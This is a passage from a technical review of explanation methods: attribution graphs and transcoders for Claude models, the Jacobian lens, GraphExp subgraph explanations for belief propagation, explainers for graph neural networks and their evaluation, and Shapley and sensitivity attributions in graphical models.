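Each entry of the matrix A is the share of one node's input that comes from another, ignoring signs. The sum over paths in A has the same form as the walk-sum of Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky for Gaussian graphical models. In those models, a cycle gives the sum infinitely many terms, and it may not converge. An attribution graph has no cycles, so its sum ends with the longest path.

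Before pruning, even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure completeness as how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. For one prompt asking for an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, one of 55 scored 0.70 and one of 27 scored 0.58. After pruning, researchers group similar features by hand to make a diagram that people can follow.

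The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows several routes to the answer. On one route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for adding those two digits, which supports answers ending in 5. Other routes estimate the sum as around 92. Together they support 95. To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 while the model ran. The answer became 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends like 9 + 9. But when they reversed the features for the final 9 instead, the answer was 91, not 92, which would end like 6 + 6.

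Features for addition are unusually easy to check, because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they relied on examples of text, mistaking the feature for 6 + 9 for one that covers all sums ending in 5. They expect worse errors for features that concern refusals, where no complete list of cases exists.

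More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in both the original model and the model with frozen attention. One layer later, the effects had similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

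Some computations do not appear in the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, it picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it does not show how the model identified that option, because the model does so largely through attention, which the method takes as given. In another example, a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, and almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. The researchers could not trace the model's refusal back through them to the request.

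The graph also leaves out inactive features, unless a researcher already suspects which one to add. In one circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents a fact about a person, the explanation may be that a "can't answer" feature stayed off. Explanations of deep networks should also cover what failed to appear, as Lacave and Díez wanted for Bayesian networks.

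### Doubts about learned features

A transcoder can reproduce a network's behaviour without following the same steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer showed seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder merged the seven into first-layer features. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

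*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a report on a one-week research project, studied this in a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. Transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results. The sparsity penalty can encourage this because it increases with every intermediate feature. The report also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where cross-layer transcoders and transcoders for each layer sometimes led to sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. As with belief propagation, an account can reproduce the answer without describing how the model reached it.

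Larger dictionaries can also split one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew. The dictionary is also not unique, as the 2025 paper *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* reports. The lasso has the same weakness, but the inputs it chooses among have names. Two dictionaries may differ in every label, and nobody has a true list of features to compare them with.

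In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks (practical uses of the features) and gave this research lower priority. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether the method does better than random baselines. This comparison is necessary because, among millions of directions, some may look meaningful by chance. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats recoverability, interpretability and utility as distinct questions. For example, every feature in the dictionary with a feature for "A and B" is interpretable, but the dictionary fails to recover the features that actually occurred.

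Attribution graphs have nevertheless spread beyond Anthropic. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

### Reading activity as words

A more recent method looks for directions that the network itself connects with words, so nobody has to train a dictionary or label its features. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change to the activity at one layer would, on average, affect the tokens the model goes on to produce. For layer l, they compute

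Jˡ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hˡ

where hˡ is the residual stream at layer l and h_final is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same or a later position. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying the activity by Jˡ and then applying the network's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging over many texts separates words that the model is generally disposed to produce from those that happen to come next in one text.

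For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 reached the top of the list at successive depths, followed by the answer, 49.

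Word directions account for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activity, but they have an outsized effect on answers of this kind. In a further test on 90 questions, the researchers split their representation of each intermediate concept into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The first part typically held 10–15% of the variance, and swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the word directions from changing.

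A word in the list may play no part in the current answer. When the passages were in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lists for several tasks. Replacing it with "French" changed the answer when the researchers asked the model to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when they asked it to continue the passage. Finding a concept in the network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network used it, and only an intervention on the particular task can show that.

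The lens is also limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues regard it as a low-compute complement to dictionaries and attribution graphs, which can show what caused a particular output. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

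### When outputs become inputs

A single forward pass has no cycles, but neither does belief propagation if we stop it after a fixed number of rounds, so the absence of cycles does little to support the contrast that Chen and colleagues draw between deep networks and graphical models. We can draw nine rounds on the triangle of accounts as a network with nine layers of six messages, where each layer depends only on the one before. In a deep network, the features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer, much as two accounts exchange messages from round to round. The triangle's layers are easier to read because every message belongs to a known pair of accounts.

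Language models also reintroduce feedback when they write more than one token. After each forward pass, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so an early token can influence all the later ones. Suppose a model writes a series of verdicts on the same account, and that if k of the first n verdicts are "fraudulent", the next one is "fraudulent" with probability (k + 1) / (n + 2). The probability that the first verdict is "fraudulent" is one half. If it is, the probability for the second rises to two thirds, although the model has received no new evidence about the account.

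The influence of the first verdict doesn't fade. If we know only that the first verdict was "fraudulent", the thousandth still has a two-thirds probability of being "fraudulent". Influence almost vanished after ten edges on the chain of accounts because it had to pass through every account in between, whereas here each verdict depends directly on all the earlier ones. Real language models don't follow this formula, but they do process their own earlier output the same way they process the user's text.

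A token can depend only on earlier tokens, so this feedback isn't strictly circular and a trace of it always ends, but the trace can become enormous. An attribution graph explains one token and treats the text before it as given. If the model wrote that text, explaining why it reached a conclusion also means explaining the earlier tokens the conclusion depends on. A 1,000-token answer has 499,500 pairs of an earlier and a later token, and 2⁹⁹⁸ possible routes from the first token to the last. Most of these routes may carry almost no influence, but the grid of accounts showed that the influence of many weak routes can add up to a strong one.

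The evidence for attribution graphs comes mostly from tasks much shorter than a long chain of written reasoning. For example, *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which tests ways to label the graphs' features, limits its claims to short factual prompts on a small model, Gemma-2-2B.

The probability of a conclusion can also be hard to compute. The network outputs the model's exact probability for the next token, not an approximation to a posterior. But the probability that a 100-token answer will call the account fraudulent is the sum of the probabilities of all the answers that do so. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of that length. In practice, researchers have to estimate the probability by generating many answers and counting how many call the account fraudulent, as they do with samples from Gibbs sampling.

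## Explaining a belief with a small subgraph

If a full account of a belief is too long to read, we can look for a small part of the graph that gives the target variable nearly the same belief. Chen and colleagues' GraphExp method searches for such subgraphs. An investigator who asks why account X looks fraudulent gets X, a few other accounts and the edges between them, and can check the calculation on this small graph by hand.

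### How GraphExp works

Let b be the belief in X on the full graph and b̃ the belief when belief propagation runs on the subgraph alone. Chen and colleagues measure the gap between them with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence:

d(b, b̃) = Σ b(x) ln (b(x) / b̃(x)) + Σ b̃(x) ln (b̃(x) / b(x))

Both sums run over the values of X, and the distance is zero only if the two beliefs are the same. For an account that is fraudulent with probability p on the full graph and q on the subgraph, the formula reduces to

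d = (p − q) × (ln (p / (1 − p)) − ln (q / (1 − q)))

If the full graph gives a probability of 50%, a subgraph that gives 52% is at a distance of 0.0016 from it, and one that gives 90% is at a distance of 0.88.

GraphExp tries to find the subgraph that minimises this distance. The subgraph must contain X and have at most C variables. It must also have no cycles, so that no message depends on itself. C is five in the main experiments, because psychological research suggests that people can handle about seven items at a time.

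The method builds its trees by beam search, keeping the k best candidates after each round. It starts with X alone. In each round, it tries attaching each new neighbouring variable to every tree it has kept, using a single edge so that no cycle can form. After C − 1 rounds, GraphExp runs belief propagation on the surviving trees and shows the user the messages. The user can choose among several trees, and the interface displays each tree's beliefs beside those of the full graph so that any gap is visible.

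Chen and colleagues give two ways to rank the candidates. The global variant runs belief propagation on every candidate tree and computes d directly. The local variant traces messages backwards, starting with the message into X that most resembles the belief in X, then finding the message that most resembles that one, and so on. A branch ends when the closest match is a variable's own leaning, because the leaning is part of the model and needs no further explanation.

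### When half an explanation is worse than none

The three accounts from the first section show how hard it can be to build an explanation one variable at a time. Y leans towards honest, W leans more strongly towards fraudulent, and X, which is connected to both, leans neither way.

| Subgraph | Belief that X is fraudulent | Distance from the full graph |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 50% | 0.14 |
| X and Y | 21% | 1.00 |
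| X and W | 89% | 0.28 |
| X, Y and W | 68% | 0 |

Showing the investigator only one of the two neighbours, W or Y, produces a larger error than showing neither. Adding Y to X alone makes the error seven times as large, and X even looks honest. If the tree already contains X and W, adding Y removes all of the remaining error.

Chen and colleagues use this example to prove that their objective is neither monotonic nor submodular. Adding a variable can make an explanation worse, and a variable can help a larger tree more than it helps a smaller tree inside it. When an objective has both properties, a greedy algorithm that adds the best element at each step is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. The usual guarantee also assumes that the algorithm can add any element at any time, whereas GraphExp can add only neighbours of the current tree. (The inequality in the 2019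 proof compares the wrong pair of distances. The correct inequality appears in *Explaining the Inferences on Large Graph Flexibly via Subgraph Search*, a technical report on the same work by Chen, Liu and colleagues.)

On these three accounts, the global search still succeeds with a limit of three variables. It adds W, although this doubles the distance, and then adds Y. But it always continues to the size limit and returns the trees from the last round, so with a limit of two variables it would return X and W, even though X alone meets all the conditions at half the distance.

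The local search stops immediately on its best branch. X's own leaning of 50% is closer to the belief of 68% than either message is, so the search treats the leaning as the best explanation, although a 50% leaning provides no evidence.

To save time, GraphExp can drop the worst-ranked candidates from all later rounds, but this pruning can also prevent it from finding a better subgraph. Chen and colleagues call pruning safe, and on the Yelp graphs the average distance stayed the same when they dropped 99% of candidates. In the example with three accounts, however, dropping the worse of the two candidates permanently removes Y, so the distance can never fall below 0.28.

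### Is the search really NP-hard?

The abstract of the 2019 paper claims a proof that finding the best tree is NP-hard. The paper's only argument is one sentence, which says that an exhaustive search over trees would solve the problem and that it is "thus" a combinatorial problem and NP-hard, much like selecting features for a classifier. This doesn't prove NP-hardness, because exhaustive search also solves easy problems, such as finding the largest number in a list. The shorter published version by Chen and colleagues repeats the claim without adding an argument.

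The claim is nevertheless true, and we can prove it with the subset product problem, which is NP-hard. Given a list of whole numbers greater than 1 and a target, the problem is to decide whether some of the numbers multiply to the target. Suppose the numbers are 2, 3, 5 and 7, the target is 15, and X has no leaning and five neighbours. Four neighbours send messages that multiply the odds that X is fraudulent by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the fifth sends a message that multiplies them by 15/210, so the odds on the full graph are 15 to 1.

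If the explanation can include at most five of the six variables, a tree that includes the fifth neighbour cannot match the odds, because it would also need the other four. So a perfect explanation exists only if some of the four numbers multiply to 15, as 3 and 5 do. The same construction works for any list of numbers and any target product, so a fast method for finding the best tree would also solve the subset product problem.

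The graph in this argument is a star, which has no cycles, so a short explanation can be hard to find even when the belief is easy to compute. The argument only works if the size limit grows with the graph. If the limit stays at five, the number of candidate trees grows only polynomially, but it can still be far too large to search on a big, dense graph.

### Results on ten networks

Chen and colleagues tested GraphExp on ten networks from four domains. Belief propagation estimates which reviews are fake in three Yelp networks, and infers the topics of papers in three citation networks and the interests of users in three social networks. The tenth network concerns pairs of proteins. The table gives each method's average distance. The random trees have the same shapes as those from the global search, and "combined" merges up to three trees from the beam into one subgraph.

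| Network | Variables | Edges per variable | Random trees | Local search | Global search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YelpChi | 105,659 | 2.6 | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.0012 | 0.0006 |
| YelpNYC | 520,200 | 2.8 | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.0011 | 0.0006 |
| YelpZip | 873,919 | 2.8 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.0013 | 0.0008 |
| Cora | 2,708 | 3.9 | 0.594 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.084 |
| Citeseer | 3,321 | 2.8 | 0.340 | 0.108 | 0.075 | 0.048 |
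| PubMed | 19,717 | 2.3 | 0.893 | 0.577 | 0.185 | 0.098 |
| YouTube | 1,138,499 | 2.6 | 0.343 | 0.321 | 0.264 | 0.225 |
| Flickr | 80,513 | 73.3 | 6.018 | 6.232 | 4.652 | 4.111 |
| BlogCatalog | 10,312 | 32.4 | 7.867 | 8.054 | 6.702 | 6.343 |
| Bioinformatics | 13,682 | 21.0 | 2.116 | 1.893 | 1.508 | 1.356 |

On the Yelp graphs, five variables reproduce a belief almost exactly. A distance of 0.0012 is roughly the difference between 50% and 51.7%. Random trees also do well there. A review has only two neighbours, its author and its product, so even a random choice has a good chance of picking the important one. Random trees beat the local search on all three graphs, partly because the local search often stops before using all five variables.

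The citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, are harder, and some of the success there is trivial. Both consist of many separate pieces, most with fewer than five papers, and a five-variable tree can include every paper in one of these small pieces.

On BlogCatalog, GraphExp's trees reproduce the beliefs poorly. Their average distance from the full graph's beliefs is 6.7, only 15% lower than the 7.9 for random trees. For a two-valued variable, a distance of 6.7 would mean something like a 97% probability of fraud on the full graph and 3% on the tree, though this comparison is rough because BlogCatalog's variables have 39 values.

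These results fit the view that dense connections matter more than size in making a graphical model hard to explain. YouTube has about a hundred times as many variables as BlogCatalog and a similar number of values per variable, but far fewer edges per variable, and its distance is only 0.26. However, the experiment doesn't isolate density. Only 5% of YouTube's variables had known labels, compared with 50% of BlogCatalog's. With so little evidence, many beliefs may have stayed close to uniform, where almost any tree could match them.

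Keeping three trees per round did not always work better than keeping one. In Chen and colleagues' table, keeping one was slightly better on YouTube, BlogCatalog and Bioinformatics, although they write that keeping three works better because it explores more possibilities. This can happen when an extra candidate looks good early on and displaces the tree that would have won.

The merged subgraphs score best on every network, but they are less readable than the trees because they average between 5.6 and 7.9 variables and merging can bring back cycles. On the triangle of accounts, merging the path X–Y–Z with the path X–Z–Y gives the whole triangle, so the explanation is as circular as the original.

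The global search took about 192 hours on one processor core to explain the reviews in YelpZip, compared with 3 hours for the local search. Pruning sped up the global search by at most a factor of 1.7, and running it on 14 cores helped much more.

### The comparison with LIME

LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, did far worse than the trees. Its average distance was 5.3 to 6.0 on the Yelp graphs and 0.9 to 1.3 on the citation networks. Chen and colleagues could not run it on the other four graphs because their variables have no features, such as the words in a paper.

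The two methods used very different information. For each target, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 200 variables with similar features. The regression used no edges or messages, although the beliefs it had to match came from messages passed along edges. GraphExp's trees use the field's own tables and leanings and run the same algorithm as the full graph. Its global search also directly minimises the distance used as the score. That distance heavily penalises confident errors, and a logistic regression can easily give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

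The comparison therefore shows that a belief on a review graph depends on the graph, but it provides little evidence about whether a tree explains the belief better than a weighted sum. A fairer baseline would have been a linear model whose inputs were the leanings or messages of nearby accounts.

### What the trees revealed about missed spam

Chen and colleagues also used the explanations to look for faults in SpEagle, the spam detector that supplied the tables and leanings for the Yelp graphs. SpEagle had missed 6,681 fake reviews on YelpChi. According to the explanations, 1,153 of these errors were due to the review node alone. They then trained a logistic regression to predict errors from four features: whether the explanation connected the review to its author, whether it connected the review to the product, and how many reviews the author and the product each had. The author's number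 of reviews contributed most to predicting that SpEagle would miss a fake. Chen and colleagues call this a serious security issue, since spammers who post a lot are more likely to escape detection.

That finding is useful to whoever runs the detector, but anyone could have counted an author's reviews without GraphExp. The 1,153 cases do depend on the explaining subgraphs. They probably came from the local search, because the global search keeps adding neighbours while there are any. If so, some may be like X above, where the search stopped at an uninformative leaning.

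A 2025 preprint, *Faithful and Diverse Subgraph as Explanation for Large Probabilistic Graphical Models*, extends GraphExp to 13 networks from four domains and reports that GraphExp outperforms existing methods on them. Like the 2019 paper, it describes the problem as NP-hard and gives the same reasons why graphical models are hard to interpret.

### What a tree cannot show

The main limit of this method is that a tree leaves out whatever a cycle adds. In the earlier triangle of accounts, every tree gives X 0.70 instead of 0.90.

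A larger tree would not help in the example of four accounts with an edge between every pair. The account whose probability rose from 51% to 99.8% stays at 51% on every tree, even one that contains all four accounts, which leaves a distance of about 3. The large distances on BlogCatalog could have the same cause, or they could arise because a tree of five variables can include at most four of a target's dozens of neighbours. Chen and colleagues did not separate these causes. Raising the size limit would help to tell them apart, since larger trees can add neighbours but can't reproduce an echo.

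Worse, a tree can match an inflated belief for the wrong reason. Suppose the triangle also has two accounts U and V, each joined only to X by a table of 0.9 and 0.1. U leans 87% towards fraudulent and V leans 87% towards honest. Their messages to X cancel exactly, so belief propagation still gives X 0.90. But a tree containing only X and U also gives X 0.90, at a distance of less than 0.0001. With a limit of four variables, the global search would keep U and leave out V, because adding V would lower the belief to 0.70. The investigator would conclude that X looks fraudulent because of U, although V cancels U's influence and the excess comes from the cycle.

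Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on GraphExp, later described it as explaining the internal computation, in contrast to their own method for finding influential variables. In this example, GraphExp reproduces the computation's result but doesn't show how the computation reached it. The distance depends only on the result, so a low score can't rule out this kind of error.

### Graph neural networks

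A graph neural network combines the difficulties of graphical models with those of deep networks. Its input is a graph in which each node has a list of numbers, such as an account's number of transactions. In each layer, every node updates its list using its neighbours' lists:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Ã H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾)

H⁽ˡ⁾ holds the lists of all nodes at layer l, Ã records which nodes are neighbours, W⁽ˡ⁾ is a table of learned weights and σ is a simple non-linear function. As in belief propagation, information spreads one edge at a time, so with three layers, only nodes within three edges can affect a given node. But this update, unlike belief propagation, can send information straight back to where it came from. After two layers, a node's list depends on its own earlier list through every neighbour, even on a tree.

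Every number on the small tree that GraphExp finds is a probability about a named account. A small subgraph for a graph neural network also has named nodes, but the numbers passed between them come from learned weights and have no labels. This subgraph narrows down which accounts matter without making the calculation any easier to understand.

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the first general method of this kind. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives its objective as

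max I(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G = G_S, X = X_S)

Y is the network's prediction, G_S is a subgraph, X_S is a selection of node features and H is entropy. Because the network is fixed, H(Y) is constant, so the best subgraph is the one on which the prediction is most certain.

This differs from matching the original prediction. Applied to the three accounts, the formula gives the belief in X an entropy of 0.90 bits on the full graph but only 0.49 bits on the tree of X and W. GNNExplainer's objective would therefore rank that tree above the complete model, whereas GraphExp's distance counts the extra confidence as an error.

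Trying every subgraph would take too long, so GNNExplainer learns a weight for each edge and feature, adjusting the weights gradually. *Generating Skyline Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Che and colleagues, 2025) describes these weights as continuous soft masks. The edges with high weights make up the explanation. During the search, the network therefore processes edges that are only partly present, which do not occur in a real graph.

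*PGM-Explainer* explains a single prediction of a graph neural network by approximating it with a small Bayesian network. Earlier methods mostly used linear functions. Suppose a network classifies an account as fraudulent only if two neighbours both look suspicious. A linear explanation gives each neighbour a separate weight, but a conditional probability table has an entry for each of the four combinations, so it can show directly that both neighbours must look suspicious.

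This assumes that graphical models are easier to read, which is reasonable for a handful of variables with simple connections. But the Bayesian network describes the graph neural network only near one prediction, and users may be tempted to apply it more widely.

### Testing explanations of graph neural networks

Researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a proposed one with. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) says that, outside synthetic settings, this makes it much harder to establish whether an explanation is faithful than whether it looks reasonable. Researchers therefore often test explanations by deleting parts of the graph.

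Qiu and colleagues distinguish factual explanations, which are subgraphs that preserve the prediction on their own, from counterfactual explanations, which are subgraphs whose removal changes the prediction. The two can differ when an account has two suspicious neighbours. If either neighbour is enough to make the account look fraudulent, one neighbour is a factual explanation, but a counterfactual explanation must include both. If both neighbours are necessary, a factual explanation must include both, but one is enough for a counterfactual explanation.

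In Qiu and colleagues' example, a network has flagged a Bitcoin address as illicit. A factual explanation contains most of the address's direct neighbours and misses more influential nodes further away. A counterfactual explanation finds those nodes but has to be large, because removing a small part of the graph doesn't change the prediction. They propose giving the user several subgraphs, each better than the others in at least one respect. GraphExp also offers several trees, but it ranks them by the same distance, so they may share the same weakness.

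Deleting an edge from a Markov random field leaves another Markov random field with its own beliefs, but a trained network is not guaranteed to give a meaningful output when an edge is deleted from its input graph. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that deletion tests can present the network with graphs unlike its training data, especially when they remove the explanation and evaluate the rest. These tests can also favour explanations with redundant parts. Edges may matter only in combination, as Y and W did for X, and *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) proposes a method aimed at such joint effects.

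A large comparison gave sobering results. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated about two million explanations with eight methods on ten tasks. One of their measures, pertinence, checks whether an explanation ranks edges better than chance. They delete edges in the order the explanation gives and record the network's output after each deletion, then do the same in random orders:

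p = (1/K) Σ 1[C_del(k) < C_rand(k)]

C_del(k) and C_rand(k) are the outputs after k deletions in the explanation's order and in a random order, and K is the number of deletions needed to change the prediction, capped at 100. The bracket is 1 when the explanation's order lowers the output more than the random order does, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average of p over many random orders. Because ties count as 0, a useless ranking will usually score a little below one half.

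No method was best overall. Several widely used methods were highly stable, meaning they gave nearly the same explanation each time, but had very low pertinence. Getting the same explanation twice is therefore not good evidence that it is pertinent. The comparison covers more tasks than most. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) notes that evaluations typically measure only a few properties and compare methods on the same models, which limits how far the results generalise.

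Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, measure whether an explanation identifies the true cause of a property. They take the nodes that an explanation marks as important and train a new network that is penalised for relying on any others. They then test it on graphs that differ systematically from the training data, such as those of heavier molecules, because true causes should continue to predict the property when other things change. The score is the relative improvement in accuracy over an ordinary network, so a rise from 60% to 66% gives a score of 10%. They trained 11,200 models to test the measure with eight explanation methods, and they argue that an explanation can closely reproduce a network's predictions without identifying the true causes.

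Nerini and colleagues argue instead that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, even if the model has learned patterns that people would not have chosen. Suppose a bank's network flags accounts because they were opened in a certain month, which happened to coincide with fraud in the training data. An explanation that identifies the month describes the network correctly but would score poorly on Zhang and colleagues' test. The bank needs that explanation to find the fault. But a chemist who wants to know which part of a molecule kills bacteria would have little use for an explanation that accurately describes a network's mistake.

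## Dividing credit among variables

A subgraph shows which accounts contributed to a conclusion, but not how much each contributed. An attribution gives every input or variable a number that measures its contribution to one output. The best-known attribution methods were designed for models that compute an output from a fixed list of inputs.

### Gradients, LIME and SHAP

The gradient of an output f with respect to an input xⱼ, ∂f/∂xⱼ, is the rate at which f changes when xⱼ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. In a linear model it is the coefficient βⱼ, and in a deep network one backward pass computes the gradients for all inputs. Suppose a credit score rises with each year of employment but levels off after ten. For an applicant with fifteen years, the gradient with respect to years of employment is zero, even though the first ten years raised the score.

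LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, looks at larger changes. It creates many altered copies z of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g, usually a linear one, by minimising

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the copies, π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original input, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the attribution.

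SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the n inputs, and v(S) is the output we expect if we know only the inputs in the set S. The credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ (|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!) × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where the sum runs over all sets S of other inputs. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. The credit is therefore the average change in v when i joins, taken over all orderings.

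*Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) explains that the Shapley value is the only rule with all four of the following properties. The credits add up to the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none of them. Inputs that always make the same difference get the same credit, and an input that never makes a difference gets no credit. If we add two games together, each input's credit in the combined game is the sum of its credits in the two games.

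### When inputs depend on one another

SHAP's credits depend on how we define v(S). *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions. Baseline SHAP gives the unknown inputs fixed reference values. Interventional SHAP draws them at random without regard to the known inputs, and conditional SHAP averages over the values they are likely to have given the known ones. The last two agree if the inputs are independent.

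Suppose two accounts are each equally likely to be honest or fraudulent, and they match with probability 0.9. A model ignores the second account and outputs 1 if the first is fraudulent and 0 otherwise. If both are fraudulent, the output is 0.5 above its average. Interventional SHAP gives the first account all 0.5, because the model's formula uses only that account. Conditional SHAP gives the first account 0.3 and the second 0.2, because the second carries information about the first. Knowing only that the second is fraudulent raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9.

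Gradients, LIME's usual perturbations and interventional SHAP all change some inputs without adjusting the others, as if the inputs were independent. This can create cases that never occur. For the machine that stops if and only if its pump fails or its fuse blows, they might create a case in which the fuse has blown but the machine is still running. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists sensitivity to correlated inputs among the known limitations of Shapley attributions.

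A graphical model consists of dependencies between variables, so an attribution must account for them to describe the model. A graphical model can compute the conditional v(S) itself, as the probability of the target given the findings in S. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that surrogate models, differentiation and feature selection cannot be applied to graphical model inference.

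For example, suppose a machine has stopped and its fuse is blown, and we want to divide the credit for the probability that the pump failed between these two findings. The probability is 0.10 before we know either finding, 0.53 if we know only about the stop, 0.10 if we know only about the fuse, and 0.10 if we know both. The Shapley values are 0.21 for the stop and −0.21 for the fuse. They correctly show that the two findings cancel, but not that the fuse matters only because the machine has stopped.

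Leanings cause less trouble than observed values because they are parameters. An analyst can change one leaning and keep the others fixed without creating an impossible case.

### Derivatives of a belief

Differentiation works for graphical models too. Darwiche, in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, represents a network as a polynomial, which the arithmetic circuits described earlier evaluate and differentiate. We have already used the derivatives with respect to the evidence switches to get posteriors. The derivatives with respect to the table entries show how much a posterior depends on each entry. *Sensitivity Analysis for Probability Assessments in Bayesian Networks* calls these sensitivity values and suggests spending experts' time on the entries where they are largest.

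In the CT scan network, the probability of a tumour after a positive scan is

0.076 / (0.076 + 0.92r)

where r is the probability of a positive scan without a tumour. At r = 0.10 the derivative is −2.5, so raising r by one percentage point lowers the probability of a tumour by about two and a half points. The same change in the probability of a positive scan with a tumour, now 0.95, moves the answer by only a quarter of a point. A hospital that wants to check the tables should start with the false positives.

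A derivative is reliable only for small changes. If r fell to 0.01, the derivative would predict a tumour probability of 68%, but the true figure would be 89%. Renooij and van der Gaag (2005), in *Exploiting Evidence-Dependent Sensitivity Bounds*, warn that even for an entry with a low sensitivity value, a fairly small change may have a large effect.

Analysts can also ask what change would produce a required answer. To raise the probability of a tumour to 60%, r would have to fall to 0.055. Chan and Darwiche extended this question to several entries at once in *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*. *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks*, by van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues, reports that in practice analysts vary one or two entries at most, because larger analyses take too much computation and are hard to interpret. *Global sensitivity analysis of uncertain parameters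 in Bayesian networks* points out that changing entries one at a time misses their joint effects, and proposes adding the uncertain entries to the network as extra variables and assessing them together.

In *Sensitivity Analysis in Markov Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2005) found that the results for Markov random fields are similar to those for Bayesian networks, because probabilities depend on the parameters in the same functional form. But the size of a parameter change has to be measured differently, because only the ratios between the entries of a compatibility table matter.

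In the field of three accounts, where Y leans towards honest and W towards fraudulent, shifting W's evidence one point towards fraudulent raises the belief that X is fraudulent by 2.2 points. The same shift in Y's evidence raises it by 1.3 points. Both derivatives are positive, even though Y's evidence makes X look more honest, because a derivative measures how the belief would change if the evidence changed, not which way the existing evidence pushed it.

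The derivative of an exact posterior is the same whichever algorithm computes it, so it can't explain the algorithm's internal computations, although Liu and colleagues describe Chan and Darwiche's method as doing so. On a graph with cycles, the sensitivity of a belief may also be very different from that of the exact posterior. In the earlier example of four accounts with an edge between every pair, moving one leaning from 50% to 51% raises the exact posterior by one point and the belief by almost fifty.

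### How GraphShapley assigns credit

GraphShapley, the method of Liu and colleagues, measures how deleting an account and its edges from the graph changes a belief. The deletion removes both the account's own leaning and any evidence that reached the target through it.

The coalitions are connected subgraphs that contain the target X. For each coalition S, belief propagation computes a belief in X on S alone, and the score ν(S) is minus the distance between this belief and the belief on the full graph. The distance is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence that GraphExp also uses. The credit for account i is

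SV(i) = average of [ν(S) − ν(S without i)]

over all coalitions S that contain both X and i.

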